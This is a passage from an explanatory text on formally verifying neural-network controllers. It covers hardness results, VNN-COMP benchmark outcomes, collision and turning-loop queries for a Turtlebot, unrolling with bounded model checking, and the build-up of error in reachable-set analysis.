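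Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with at most four units in each layer. Having few inputs does help. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units has at most about n^(hd) regions in which it is linear, by a formula in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). The corridor network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has 2¹²⁸ conceivable combinations of ReLU states but at most about 17 million regions, few enough for an algorithm to check one by one.

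Froese and colleagues also showed that checking every region is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis by finding faster algorithms. The optimality result is therefore no longer supported, but the refutation does not itself provide a better verification method. P versus NP remains open, and the proofs of NP-completeness still stand. Another result by Froese and colleagues also stands, and it rests on the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. It rules out any algorithm in which extra inputs multiply the running time but do not change how it grows with network size.

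Theorists are already looking for replacements. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues for the older Satisfiability Hypothesis. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states this hypothesis as the claim that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves every satisfiability problem of L bits in time proportional to 2 to the power L^(1−ε). The new algorithms are slower than that, so they do not contradict it.

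The refutation is unlikely to speed up any verifier. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), such algorithms bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Verification may not inherit even the theoretical gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that a problem with n unknowns loses the gain if its translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables. Translating a verification query would probably require many extra variables to represent the digits of its real numbers.

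### What current tools can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical queries are much easier. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in the main track.

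The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It combines branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes it tunes automatically, and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An intentionally simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, solved 1,551. These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

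| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

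A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is almost two thousand times the size of the vision transformers, but some of its queries let only one pixel vary. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the organisers of the transformer benchmark removed the queries that a basic method could prove.

The results for small controllers are encouraging. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each. In the first attempts to verify them, queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The corridor network is smaller and should be easier to verify.

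These figures depend on the tools being right. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came third, had no deductions, α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of these were false proofs. But false proofs may also go unnoticed, since the organisers usually discover a wrong UNSAT only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT returned UNSAT for all 200 queries, far more than any other entry. It may have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed queries for which they could find counterexamples, so a broken tool that always returned UNSAT could have had the same score. Two other benchmarks, one of them built from 3-SAT formulas, address this problem by including queries whose answers are known in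 advance. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every UNSAT.

Many verifiers also calculate with exact real numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounded ones, so an output very close to the boundary of Q can fall on one side in the proof and the other in operation. The 2026 rules treated a counterexample as decisive only if its input met P exactly and its output, as computed by one fixed program, met Q exactly. If the output missed Q by up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had returned UNSAT.

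### One decision at a time

A query concerns a single evaluation of the network, so it has no "next" or "eventually" and doesn't describe how the world changes after the action. Suppose a verifier proves that the corridor network always backs away when fewer than two cells ahead are free. The proof is correct, but the robot still never reaches the desk. No condition on the network's three scores can express F desk, the requirement that the robot eventually reaches the desk.

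Collision avoidance has the same problem. A proof that the robot never moves forward into an occupied cell does not establish G ¬hit if a person can step into its path as it moves. Conversely, a SAT answer may be harmless. The verifier might find that the network chooses "forward" at "zero free, nine to go", but the robot never makes that observation in a corridor whose only obstacle is the door at cell 6.

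Marzari and colleagues call methods that analyse one decision *step-wise*, and methods that analyse whole runs *multi-step*. Their survey's comparison table lists only three multi-step methods, two of which offer probabilistic guarantees. All the general-purpose verifiers in the comparison, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, are step-wise. The survey notes that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks.

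Tools that check one step at a time can still contribute to multi-step proofs if the user encodes more of the system in the query. The cersyve networks, for example, already contain a model of how the controlled system moves. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's query language, also allows a query to contain several copies of a network, which could represent successive decisions. The user still has to supply the model of the environment that connects one decision to the next.

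Adding time also makes the problem harder. Bournez and colleagues studied networks whose output becomes their next input, and asked whether any starting point in a given box can reach a target box within T steps. Even with four units per layer, this problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, which makes the input at least T symbols long. If T is written in decimal, where a million steps takes only seven digits, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, even if P = NP. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

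## How were collisions and endless turning checked on a real robot?

Amir and colleagues checked for endless turning on the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot common in research laboratories. They put several copies of its network into one query and encoded how each action changes the next observation. The study was posted in 2022 and published at a verification conference in 2023. To their knowledge, they were the first to use existing verifiers to find both unsafe and ineffective learned controllers for a real robot. They started with the same two requirements as in the corridor, never to collide and eventually to arrive, but had to replace the second with a weaker one.

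### The robot and its 780 controllers

The Turtlebot had to drive without a map to a target in an arena with obstacles. Its network had nine inputs. Seven came from lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. The beams were 30° apart, from directly left to directly right, and reached one metre. The other two inputs were the angle and the distance to the target. All inputs ran from 0 to 1, so a lidar reading of 0.185 meant an obstacle 18.5 centimetres away.

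The network had two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and output three scores, for moving forward, turning left and turning right. Each turn rotated the robot 30° on the spot. The network had 483 weights and constants, about a tenth as many as the corridor network.

The team trained policies with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the return from each action. Reinforce adjusts action probabilities directly, and PPO does so using a second network that estimates returns. For each algorithm, the team used 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed, each trained for a different length of time, for a total of 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in all. Each policy had succeeded at least 96% of the time in training, so success rate was little help in choosing among them.

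The reward for each step was three times the reduction in the distance to the target, minus 0.001. Reaching the target added 1, and a collision subtracted 1. A robot turning on the spot therefore loses only 0.001 per step. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) trained a similar robot with a discount factor of 0.99 in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*. With that discount, turning forever brings a total penalty of 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for a collision. Suppose a policy can either turn forever or try to squeeze past an obstacle, which ends in arrival or a collision. If we ignore the reward for getting closer and the discount on the outcome, trying has the higher expected return only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time.

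### The collision query

Turns leave the robot where it is, so only "forward" can cause a collision. Amir and colleagues wrote three collision requirements, for an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. The last two concern the beams 30° to either side of the front one, because the robot is wide enough to hit an obstacle there if it moves forward.

To write out the query for an obstacle straight ahead, let x₀ to x₆ be the lidar readings from left to right, so that x₃ is the front one. Let x₇ be the angle to the target and x₈ the distance, and let y₀, y₁ and y₂ be the scores for forward, left and right. The precondition P is

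- 0.135 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.185
- xᵢ ≥ 0.2 for the other six lidar readings
- x₈ is large enough that the robot has not yet arrived.

The postcondition Q is y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂.

The first line of P puts an obstacle so close that one step forward will hit it. The second keeps the other directions clear, so the robot has a better option. The target can be in any direction, including straight behind the obstacle, where the network is probably most likely to send the robot forward. SAT therefore means that, for some readings within these bounds, the network drives the robot into the obstacle.

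P lets each reading vary independently of the others. This suits a robot without a map, which may meet any arrangement of obstacles, but it would be a poor description of a known building.

### Why arrival became the absence of loops

The natural progress requirement is F target, which means that the robot eventually reaches the target. To check it, a verifier would have to know what the robot will see after each forward step, which depends on the arena. No controller can reach the target in every possible arena, because a wall may surround the target. The requirement would have to be limited to arenas with a free path, but the network's nine inputs do not describe the arena well enough to express this restriction.

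Amir and colleagues therefore checked only that the robot never turns on the spot for ever. Turning has a predictable effect on the sensors, even without a map.

A violation of this weaker requirement is a lasso, a path that leads into a loop. If nothing else in the arena moves, a lasso disproves F target (the robot eventually reaches the target) for that arena, but the absence of such loops does not prove it.

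### Sliding the readings from one sensor to the next

The beams are 30° apart and the robot turns by 30°, so after a turn each beam points where its neighbour pointed before. Amir and colleagues call this a sliding window. When the robot turns left, an object that was straight ahead is now 30° to its right. With t for the step, the rules for a left turn are

- xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ₋₁(t), for i from 1 to 6
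- x₇(t + 1) = x₇(t) + 1/12
- x₈(t + 1) = x₈(t).

The 1/12 is 30° as a fraction of a full circle. A right turn reverses the shift and subtracts 1/12 from the angle. The study's appendix appears to omit the time index from the shift equation, which would make neighbouring sensors give the same reading at the same moment. The version above therefore follows the main text, and it agrees with the equations Bassan and colleagues later published.

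Six of the seven readings carry over from one step to the next, and only the sensor at the leading edge gets a new one. The simplest loop alternates between left and right, and involves eight directions in total. If a to h are the distances to the nearest obstacle in those directions, from left to right, the loop looks like this:

| Step | Readings of sensors 0 to 6 | Angle to target | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
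| 0 | b, c, d, e, f, g, h | θ | left |
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f, g | θ + 1/12 | right |
| 2 | b, c, d, e, f, g, h | θ | left again |

Step 2 is identical to step 0, so the query needs only two copies of the network. The verifier searches for a combination of eight readings, an angle and a distance at which the first copy chooses "left" and the second chooses "right". If it finds one, a robot in that state will keep turning left and right forever, much like the corridor robot that shuffled in front of its door.

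The other two queries look for a robot that keeps turning the same way. Each turn is 30 degrees, so the robot faces its original direction after 12 turns, and these queries need 12 copies of the network. They use 12 readings arranged in a ring, and each copy receives seven neighbouring ones. Because a full turn passes through every heading, the queries can start at the heading where the angle is lowest. Adding 1/12 eleven times then covers all 12 headings without taking the angle past 1, where it would have to start again from 0.

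The 12 copies contain 384 ReLUs, and 14 inputs can vary (12 readings, the angle and the distance). That is more ReLUs than an ACAS Xu network has, and almost three times as many inputs.

### Three queries cover every way of turning for ever

These checks cover every way the robot could keep turning on the spot forever, as long as nothing else moves. The robot has only 12 headings, and its controller always makes the same choice at each one. If it never chooses "forward" and always turns the same way, it keeps circling, which one of the 12-step queries would find. If it never chooses "forward" but changes direction, at some point it turns one way and then back. This returns it to the heading it just left, where it makes the same choice as before, so it is in the alternating loop. For example, it can't repeat a pattern of two turns left and two turns right, because after the first right turn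 it is back at a heading where it turned left, and it turns left again.

A policy that passes all three queries must therefore choose "forward" at least once in any 12 consecutive decisions before the robot reaches the target. This holds only under the queries' assumptions, which include exact turns and, in the version Bassan and colleagues wrote out, lidar readings of at least 0.2 throughout. The forward step might not bring the robot closer to the target.

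### What the verifier found

Checking 780 policies against six requirements took 4,680 queries. The verifier found that 752 policies (96%) violated at least one of the collision requirements, and 778 violated at least one of the six. This left two candidates, although all 780 policies had looked good in training.

The verifier answered all 2,340 collision queries and found violations in 2,126. Each training algorithm had 780 queries, with 765 violations for DDQN, 761 for Reinforce and 600 for PPO. PPO did clearly better than the other two, but its policies still failed more than three quarters of their collision checks.

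The results for loops, out of 260 policies in each row, were as follows.

| Algorithm | Requirement | Violated | Held | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | no alternating loop | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| DDQN | no endless left turn | 56 | 77 | 127 |
| DDQN | no endless right turn | 56 | 61 | 143 |
| Reinforce | no alternating loop | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforce | no endless left turn | 5 | 185 | 70 |
| Reinforce | no endless right turn | 120 | 97 | 43 |
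| PPO | no alternating loop | 256 | 4 | 0 |
| PPO | no endless left turn | 30 | 198 | 32 |
| PPO | no endless right turn | 26 | 198 | 36 |

All but four policies can get stuck in the alternating loop. The two policies without a known violation must be among those four, so they came from PPO, as all four did.

Of the policies trained with Reinforce, 46% would turn right for ever on some readings, but only 2% would turn left for ever. Nothing in the robot's task favours one side, and a success rate would not have shown this imbalance.

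The last column matters when comparing algorithms because the verifier timed out on 451 queries, or 9.6% of the total. All of these were 12-step queries, and they were unevenly distributed across the algorithms. The verifier timed out on more than half of the 12-step queries for DDQN, so the share of DDQN policies that can turn left forever is somewhere between 22% and 70%. For PPO, the range is 12% to 24%. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which of the two algorithms does better on this requirement. For endless right turns, Reinforce is certainly worse than PPO, since its range of 46% to 63% is above PPO's range of 10% to 24%.

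A policy with a success rate of at least 96% can still fail these checks, because it fails a check if a single combination of readings within the bounds triggers the bad choice.

### Searching with gradients instead

A gradient search can look for violations with less computation than verification. It starts from some observation and repeatedly adjusts the readings in the direction that most increases the score of the bad action. Amir and colleagues compared the two methods on the collision requirements. The gradient search found 1,421 violations and the verifier found 2,126, so the search missed 705, or about a third.

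The search found no violation in 919 of the 2,340 queries. Counting those as passes would have been wrong for 705 of them, or 77%. The verifier proved the other 214 safe within the bounds of the query.

Gradient search is still a sensible first step, because any violation it finds is real. But when choosing among these 780 policies, failing to find a violation this way would have been very little evidence that a policy was safe.

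### Too much caution

A policy can also pass the collision checks by staying far from everything. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how close an obstacle ahead could be before a policy would no longer move forward. One can find this distance by changing the bounds on the front reading and repeating the collision query until the result changes. The distance was 0.42 metres for one policy and 0.88 metres for another.

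The lidar reaches only one metre, so the second policy treats nearly everything it can detect ahead as a barrier. Suppose the target is half a metre in front of a wall and the robot approaches the wall head-on. The first policy can drive to the target, but the second stops 38 centimetres short and has to approach from the side, if it can reach the target at all. Both policies are safe with respect to the original query, so a designer who looked only at that query would have no reason to prefer the first.

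This check uses a single decision, so it takes as little compute as the collision query. It gives some information about progress without requiring a map, but it does not show that the bolder policy reaches its goal.

### On the physical robot

Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a real Turtlebot. They reported that policies that verification had classed as poor behaved badly, and they published a video. They did not say how many policies they tested or how many trials they ran, so the tests show that some of the predicted failures occur on a real robot but not how often.

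This still matters, especially for the loops, because the sliding window assumes that the robot turns by exactly 30° and that each sensor then reads exactly what its neighbour read before. Real wheels slip and sensors are noisy, which could have nudged the robot out of every loop the verifier found.

The loops can be sensitive to where obstacles are. In one simulated arena from the study, the robot turned right and left forever. With an extra obstacle 30° to the robot's left, the network received different readings and the robot drove to the target. Testing only the second arena would have missed the fault.

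The code and benchmarks are public. *Artifact for Paper* (2022) is a 1.8-gigabyte package that runs on a virtual machine. Other researchers can use it to repeat the queries or to try the unanswered ones with newer verifiers.

### What an UNSAT answer leaves out

The bounds in the collision query exclude some ordinary situations. If the robot faces a flat wall at a distance d, the beams 30° to either side of the front one hit the wall at d/cos 30°, or about 1.15d. At d = 0.15 they read 0.173, which is below the required 0.2. The query therefore covers a flat wall straight ahead only if it is between 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres away. The other two collision queries also allow only one close reading, so they don't cover the excluded distances either. If a forward step covers a few centimetres, the robot can get from 19 centimetres to 15 without being in the range the proof covers.

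Thin obstacles can also go undetected. At a distance of 18.5 centimetres, neighbouring beams are 9.6 centimetres apart, so a chair leg can stand between them without affecting any reading. No condition on the network's inputs can rule out a collision with something the sensors don't detect. Ruling out these collisions would take more beams or a memory of earlier readings.

The loop queries don't cover any loop that includes a forward move. For example, the robot could drive around a square forever by repeatedly moving forward once and then turning left three times. It would return to its starting position and heading every 16 steps, but it could pass all three loop queries because it chooses "forward" every fourth step.

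Adding forward moves to the queries is difficult because the readings no longer simply shift from one sensor to the next. After a step forward, each beam hits a different part of the arena, and the new distances depend on shapes that the robot has never measured. If the query let the new readings take any value, the verifier could return loops that require a different arena at every step, and most of them would probably be impossible. Fixing the readings with a map would limit the result to that map. Bassan and colleagues' later work kept the restriction that every step except perhaps the last is a turn.

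Another limitation is that the encoding counts a violation only if the bad action's score is highest by at least a chosen margin. This avoids reporting near-ties, which rounding could reverse. But a robot takes the action with the highest score, however small the lead. If the margin were 0.01 and "forward" scored 2.005 against 2.000 for "left", the robot would drive into the obstacle and the verifier would still return UNSAT. UNSAT therefore means only that the bad action never leads by the margin or more. The same limitation applies to the argument above that a policy must move forward at least once in 12 decisions.

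The study also treats stochastic policies as deterministic. Reinforce and PPO train networks that give each action a probability, and the queries assume that the robot always takes the most probable one. If it does so in operation, nothing is lost. If it draws its actions at random, the results change in both directions:

- A proof about collisions becomes weaker. "Forward" can have a probability of up to nearly one half without being the most probable action, so a policy that passed could still crash often.
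- A loop becomes less serious. If the robot follows the loop with probability 0.99 at each step, it has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps.

### Which violations matter

A SAT answer may involve readings that the robot never encounters, as in the corridor. For example, the verifier may return seven lidar readings that alternate between 0.2 and 1, with the target directly behind the robot. A few posts could produce these readings, but the robot may never encounter such an arrangement. In a known building, many of the 2,126 violations could be false alarms.

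One response is to measure how much of the input region is unsafe. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses ProVe, a tool that repeatedly splits the region into smaller boxes until it can classify them as safe or unsafe, up to a chosen precision. The unsafe share of the total volume is the *adversarial rate*. Policies with rates of 0.001% and 60% both give SAT, so the rate gives engineers useful information that the SAT result does not.

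The volume of unsafe inputs doesn't measure how likely a collision is, because that also depends on how often the robot encounters those inputs. Even a tiny unsafe region is dangerous if the robot passes through it every day. Corsi and colleagues therefore also started simulated robots near the violating inputs and counted how often they collided. They did this first in a simple grid world, with 25 policies that had each made about 120,000 moves in testing without a collision. Formal analysis showed that policies that look completely safe in such tests can still make unsafe choices, often in small parts of the input region that random testing is unlikely to reach.

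In the grid world, unlike in the Turtlebot's arena, a finite list of one-step requirements covers every possible collision. Each move has a known result, and four sensors report whether the neighbouring cells contain an obstacle, so the robot can collide only by moving towards an obstacle it has detected. A policy with an adversarial rate of zero can therefore never collide. For the newer Turtlebot 4, which has 15 lidar readings and continuous speeds, Corsi and colleagues aimed to prove a fixed list of requirements that they said did not cover all collisions.

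*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the same position on navigation without a map. It lists constraints for obstacles in front and to the sides, and states that they do not guarantee absolute safety. The front constraint improves on the fixed bound of 0.185 by taking the robot's speed into account. If x₃ is the front reading and y₀ the speed output, the robot must avoid

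x₃ − 0.17 < 0.015·y₀.

The left side is the reading minus a fixed allowance of 0.17, and the right side grows with the speed. At full speed, y₀ = 1, an obstacle at 0.18 violates the constraint because 0.01 is less than 0.015. At half speed, the same obstacle satisfies it because 0.01 is more than 0.0075. The constraint therefore lets the robot get closer to an obstacle when it is moving slowly.

Measuring the unsafe region exactly takes much more computation than finding one violation. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues on VCAS, a small benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The probabilistic method is useful for deciding where to retrain a policy, but it cannot replace an UNSAT answer because it may miss a small unsafe region.

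### Explaining a run of turns

Bassan and colleagues instead used the sliding window to explain why a Turtlebot made a particular series of turns. They defined an explanation as a set of input values that forces the network to take the same actions, whatever the other inputs are. Such a set could help an engineer find which readings keep a robot turning.

They recorded 100 runs of six to eight steps from networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. They also explained initial parts of these runs, for 647 cases in total. Explanations contained 24 input values on average when they explained each step separately and joined the results, but about six when they took the links between steps into account. A reading fixed at one step also determines the neighbouring reading at the next step, so the explanation doesn't need to include both.

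The smaller explanations took much more computing time. Separate explanations took about a second per case. When the whole run was encoded in one query, as in the loop checks, explanations took 1,084 seconds on average, and 9% of cases timed out even with a limit of three hours per step. Finding the smallest explanation this way succeeded in only 27% of cases. A method that works backwards through the steps, without encoding the whole run at once, solved 97% of cases in an average of 267 seconds.

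## What happens when the check covers many steps?

The Turtlebot's loop checks put up to 12 copies of a network into one query. Engineers call this *unrolling*, and it works for any system whose surroundings they can describe with constraints that a verifier accepts. Using it to check every run up to a fixed length is called *bounded model checking*. This method can check behaviour over many steps, but each extra step makes the query larger and usually much slower to solve.

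### One copy of the network for each step

To unroll a system, the user supplies a condition Start for the starting states, a condition Bad for the states to avoid, and a relation Step(x, x′). This relation is true if the system can go from state x to state x′ in one step, given the action that the network chooses in x. The query for a violation of safety within k states is

Start(x₁) ∧ Step(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (Bad(x₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(xₖ)).

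To look for a run that never reaches its goal, the user replaces the last bracket with the conditions that none of the k states is a goal state and that xₖ equals one of the earlier states. The corridor robot that shuffles in front of the door passes through cells 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, so its sixth state repeats its fourth. If it must start in cell 0, the query returns UNSAT for every k up to 5 and SAT for k = 6. If Start also allows cell 3 with the door shut, the query already returns SAT for k = 3.

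The size of the query grows in proportion to k, so ten copies of the corridor network have 1,280 ReLUs instead of 128. The number of cases can grow much faster. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, and k copies have up to 2^(kn). Counting only the regions in which the network is linear doesn't avoid the problem. The corridor network has at most about 17 million such regions for one decision, but the same bound for two decisions is about 280 trillion, not counting any cases in the model of the corridor.

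Often nobody knows the exact Step relation, because it depends on other people or on a network of other computers. The user can choose a permissive relation that allows every step the real system can take and possibly others. UNSAT is still a valid proof for runs of the checked length, but SAT may describe a run that the real system could never produce.

### Sending data, streaming video and scheduling jobs

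Eliyahu and colleagues built unrolling into a tool called whiRL, which passes the combined query to the verifier Marabou. They tried it on three published controllers for computer systems. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve selects the resolution of each piece of a video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster. They had to replace Aurora's smooth activation functions with ReLUs and retrain it, and make the other two controllers deterministic, so the results apply to the modified versions and not the originals.

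Aurora's network receives the last ten values of three statistics about delays and lost packets. At each step, the values of each statistic shift by one place and a new one is added, much as the Turtlebot's lidar readings moved from sensor to sensor. The table gives the results for four requirements.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| On an excellent connection, do not keep the same rate for ever | no violation up to k = 10 |
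| On an excellent connection, eventually raise the rate | violated at k = 2 |
| When many packets are lost, lower the rate at once | violated at k = 1 |
| If many packets keep getting lost, eventually lower the rate | no violation up to k = 8, no answer for k = 9 or 10 |

In the second case, Aurora kept lowering its rate on an excellent connection until it reached the minimum, and stayed there. For the last requirement, queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes for k = 4 to 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. Queries for larger k exceeded the 24-hour limit, so the completed ones rule out only short loops.

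A search for loops would find nothing in Pensieve, because no state can repeat. One of its inputs is the number of pieces left in the video, which falls at every step. Eliyahu and colleagues instead asked whether the bad behaviour could last for k steps, which turns the requirement into one with a deadline. For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a short video that Pensieve streamed at the lowest resolution after the first piece, although every download was fast. It found no case up to k = 8 in which Pensieve kept choosing higher resolutions on a very slow connection. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward caused this pattern, because it heavily penalised pauses in playback.

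For DeepRM, whiRL refuted three of four requirements with a single copy of the network. For example, in some states DeepRM tried to start a job when the processor and memory were fully in use.

Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora during its seven training episodes. After the first episode, it already passed the two checks that the final network passed, and it failed the other two throughout. Changing the reward, or overriding the network in these situations, therefore looks more promising than extending the same training.

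### Formulas with and without a deadline

Hosseini and colleagues extended unrolling to every LTL formula and to networks with memory. A formula with deadlines unfolds into statements about single steps. To check a statement about step i, they write the first i steps as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if it is active and 0 if it isn't. If one step needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)m. There are finitely many combinations of zeros and ones, and each leaves an ordinary linear problem, so the procedure always finishes in principle.

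Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable. A piecewise-linear system can store a computer's whole memory in the digits of a real number and carry out one instruction per step. So a method that always decided whether such a system eventually reaches a chosen state would also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This is what the available partial methods can do for the three main kinds of formula:

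| Method | G p (always p) | F p (eventually p) | p U q (p until q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling to a fixed length | can refute | can prove | can do either |
| Lasso search | neither | can refute | can refute |
| Inductive invariant | can prove | can refute | can refute |

Unrolling proves F p (p eventually holds) if every run reaches p within k steps. A run that hasn't reached p by then may still do so later, but a lasso, a run that enters a loop without ever reaching p, refutes F p. Finding no lasso within k steps doesn't prove F p, because there may be a longer loop or a failing run that never repeats. The usual way to prove G p (p always holds) is with an inductive invariant, a set of states that no step leaves.

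Lasso search needs an exact description of the system, because an over-approximation may contain loops that the real system doesn't have. The algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print can also report false loops, because it reports one whenever the set of states possible at one step overlaps the set possible at an earlier step. For example, if the corridor robot may start in cell 0 or cell 1 and always moves forward, cell 1 is possible at both step 0 and step 1, but no run visits it twice. The query must require a single run to return to the same state, as whiRL's does.

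### How far the search got with memory

Hosseini and colleagues tested networks with memory in standard simulations, allowing 10,000 seconds per query. One test required a network to eventually swing a pendulum upright. They searched runs of up to 20 steps for three networks and four definitions of "upright", which made 12 queries. The fast method of propagating bounds settled none of them on its own, and at least half of the queries on the two-layer network timed out.

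Their clearest timings come from a simulated lunar lander in wind. Its network had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the check was whether the lander's tilt would be within a given angle after exactly t steps. The ranges cover three different angles.

| Method | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the network to one without memory (2019) | 22–25 s | 7,972–8,649 s | timed out |
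| Mixed-integer program (2023) | 6–7 s | 78–84 s | 1,392–2,241 s |
| The same, with bounds computed first (2025) | 0.1 s or less | 50–56 s | 396–553 s |

The newest method first propagates bounds through all the steps, which leaves the solver with fewer unstable ReLUs. At step 10, it is 3.5 to 4 times faster than the 2023 method, though Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain as an order of magnitude. Its query time still grows by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 per step from step 5 to step 10. At that rate, a query about step 20 would take between 7 and 19 hours.

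They also proved, using invariants and in 5 to 12 seconds per query, that one network keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart for ever. (As printed, the formula limits the pole's tilt on one side only.)

For teams of two and four simulated robots, the paper reports checks of two nested formulas with deadlines of up to nine steps. It reports that F≤t G≤t landmark holds, which means that a robot reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays at one for t steps. It reports that G≤t F≤t landmark fails, which means that at some point within the first t steps, the robot begins t steps away from any landmark. The two results cannot both be right, because the first formula implies the second, so the paper has probably swapped them.

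### How small errors add up

A tool can check all runs at once by computing the *reachable set* for each step, which contains every state the system can be in at that step. If no reachable set up to step k contains a collision, no run collides by step k. Exact reachable sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. These shapes are over-approximations, meaning they can include states the system can't reach. Each step starts from the previous step's shape, so the excess can build up.

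Hosseini and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate by hand. A network receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, at every step, each between 0 and 1, and remembers its previous output z, which starts at 0. It computes

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + old z).

The output is always 0. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁, and otherwise it is −x₁ − x₂. Neither is ever positive, so z never rises above 0.

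Interval bounds put y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, so they allow y₁ − y₂ to be as high as 1, which would require y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 together. This can't happen, because y₁ is 1 only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is also 1. The intervals leave out this connection, and the resulting error accumulates in the memory. The upper bound on z is 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. A tool using these bounds can prove "the output is at most 2" at step 2 but not at step 3, although the true output hasn't changed.

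The linear bounds used by today's leading verifiers delay the problem. With the usual upper line for y₁, the bound on z rises by 0.5 per step instead of 1, so the proof fails at step 5. Splitting on whether the ReLU in y₁ is active removes the error. A tool that splits at each step and then records that z is 0 needs two cases per step, or 40 for 20 steps. Carrying every combination forward would take 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Summarising each step works here because the summary happens to be exact.

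Boxes also lose precision when the set of states rotates. A square turned by 45° needs an upright box √2 times as wide to contain it. If every step turns the set by 45°, the true set returns to its original position after eight steps, but a tool that draws a new upright box around the previous one at each step ends up with a box 16 times as wide.

The alternative is to analyse several steps jointly and keep the connections between them. This gives tighter sets but larger problems to solve, so many tools first analyse one step at a time and analyse steps jointly only where the result is too loose.

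### Reaching a goal and avoiding an obstacle

Most work on reachable sets concerns *reach-avoid* properties. Given a set of starting states, a goal set, an avoid set and a limit of T steps, every run from a starting state must enter the goal set by step T and stay out of the avoid set throughout. Both requirements are limited to T steps, so both are safety properties.

*Forward analysis* computes the reachable sets from the starting states. To prove avoidance, it shows that none of them overlaps the avoid set. To prove arrival, tools usually look for one step at which the whole reachable set lies inside the goal, which is more than the property requires. Suppose a car drives through the goal and is inside it only at step 9 from one starting point and only at step 10 from another. Every run reaches the goal, but there is no single step at which all the runs are inside it. Dividing the starting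 states into smaller groups can solve this.

*Backward analysis* starts from the goal or avoid set and finds the earlier states that lead there. If disturbances such as wind can affect the system, there are two answers. Suppose a cart moves 1 metre to the left at each step, give or take 0.2 metres, and the target lies between 0 and 1 metre.

| Steps before the target | Positions from which the cart may land in it | Positions from which it must |
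|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 2.2 m | 1.2 to 1.8 m |
| 2 | 1.6 to 3.4 m | 2.4 to 2.6 m |
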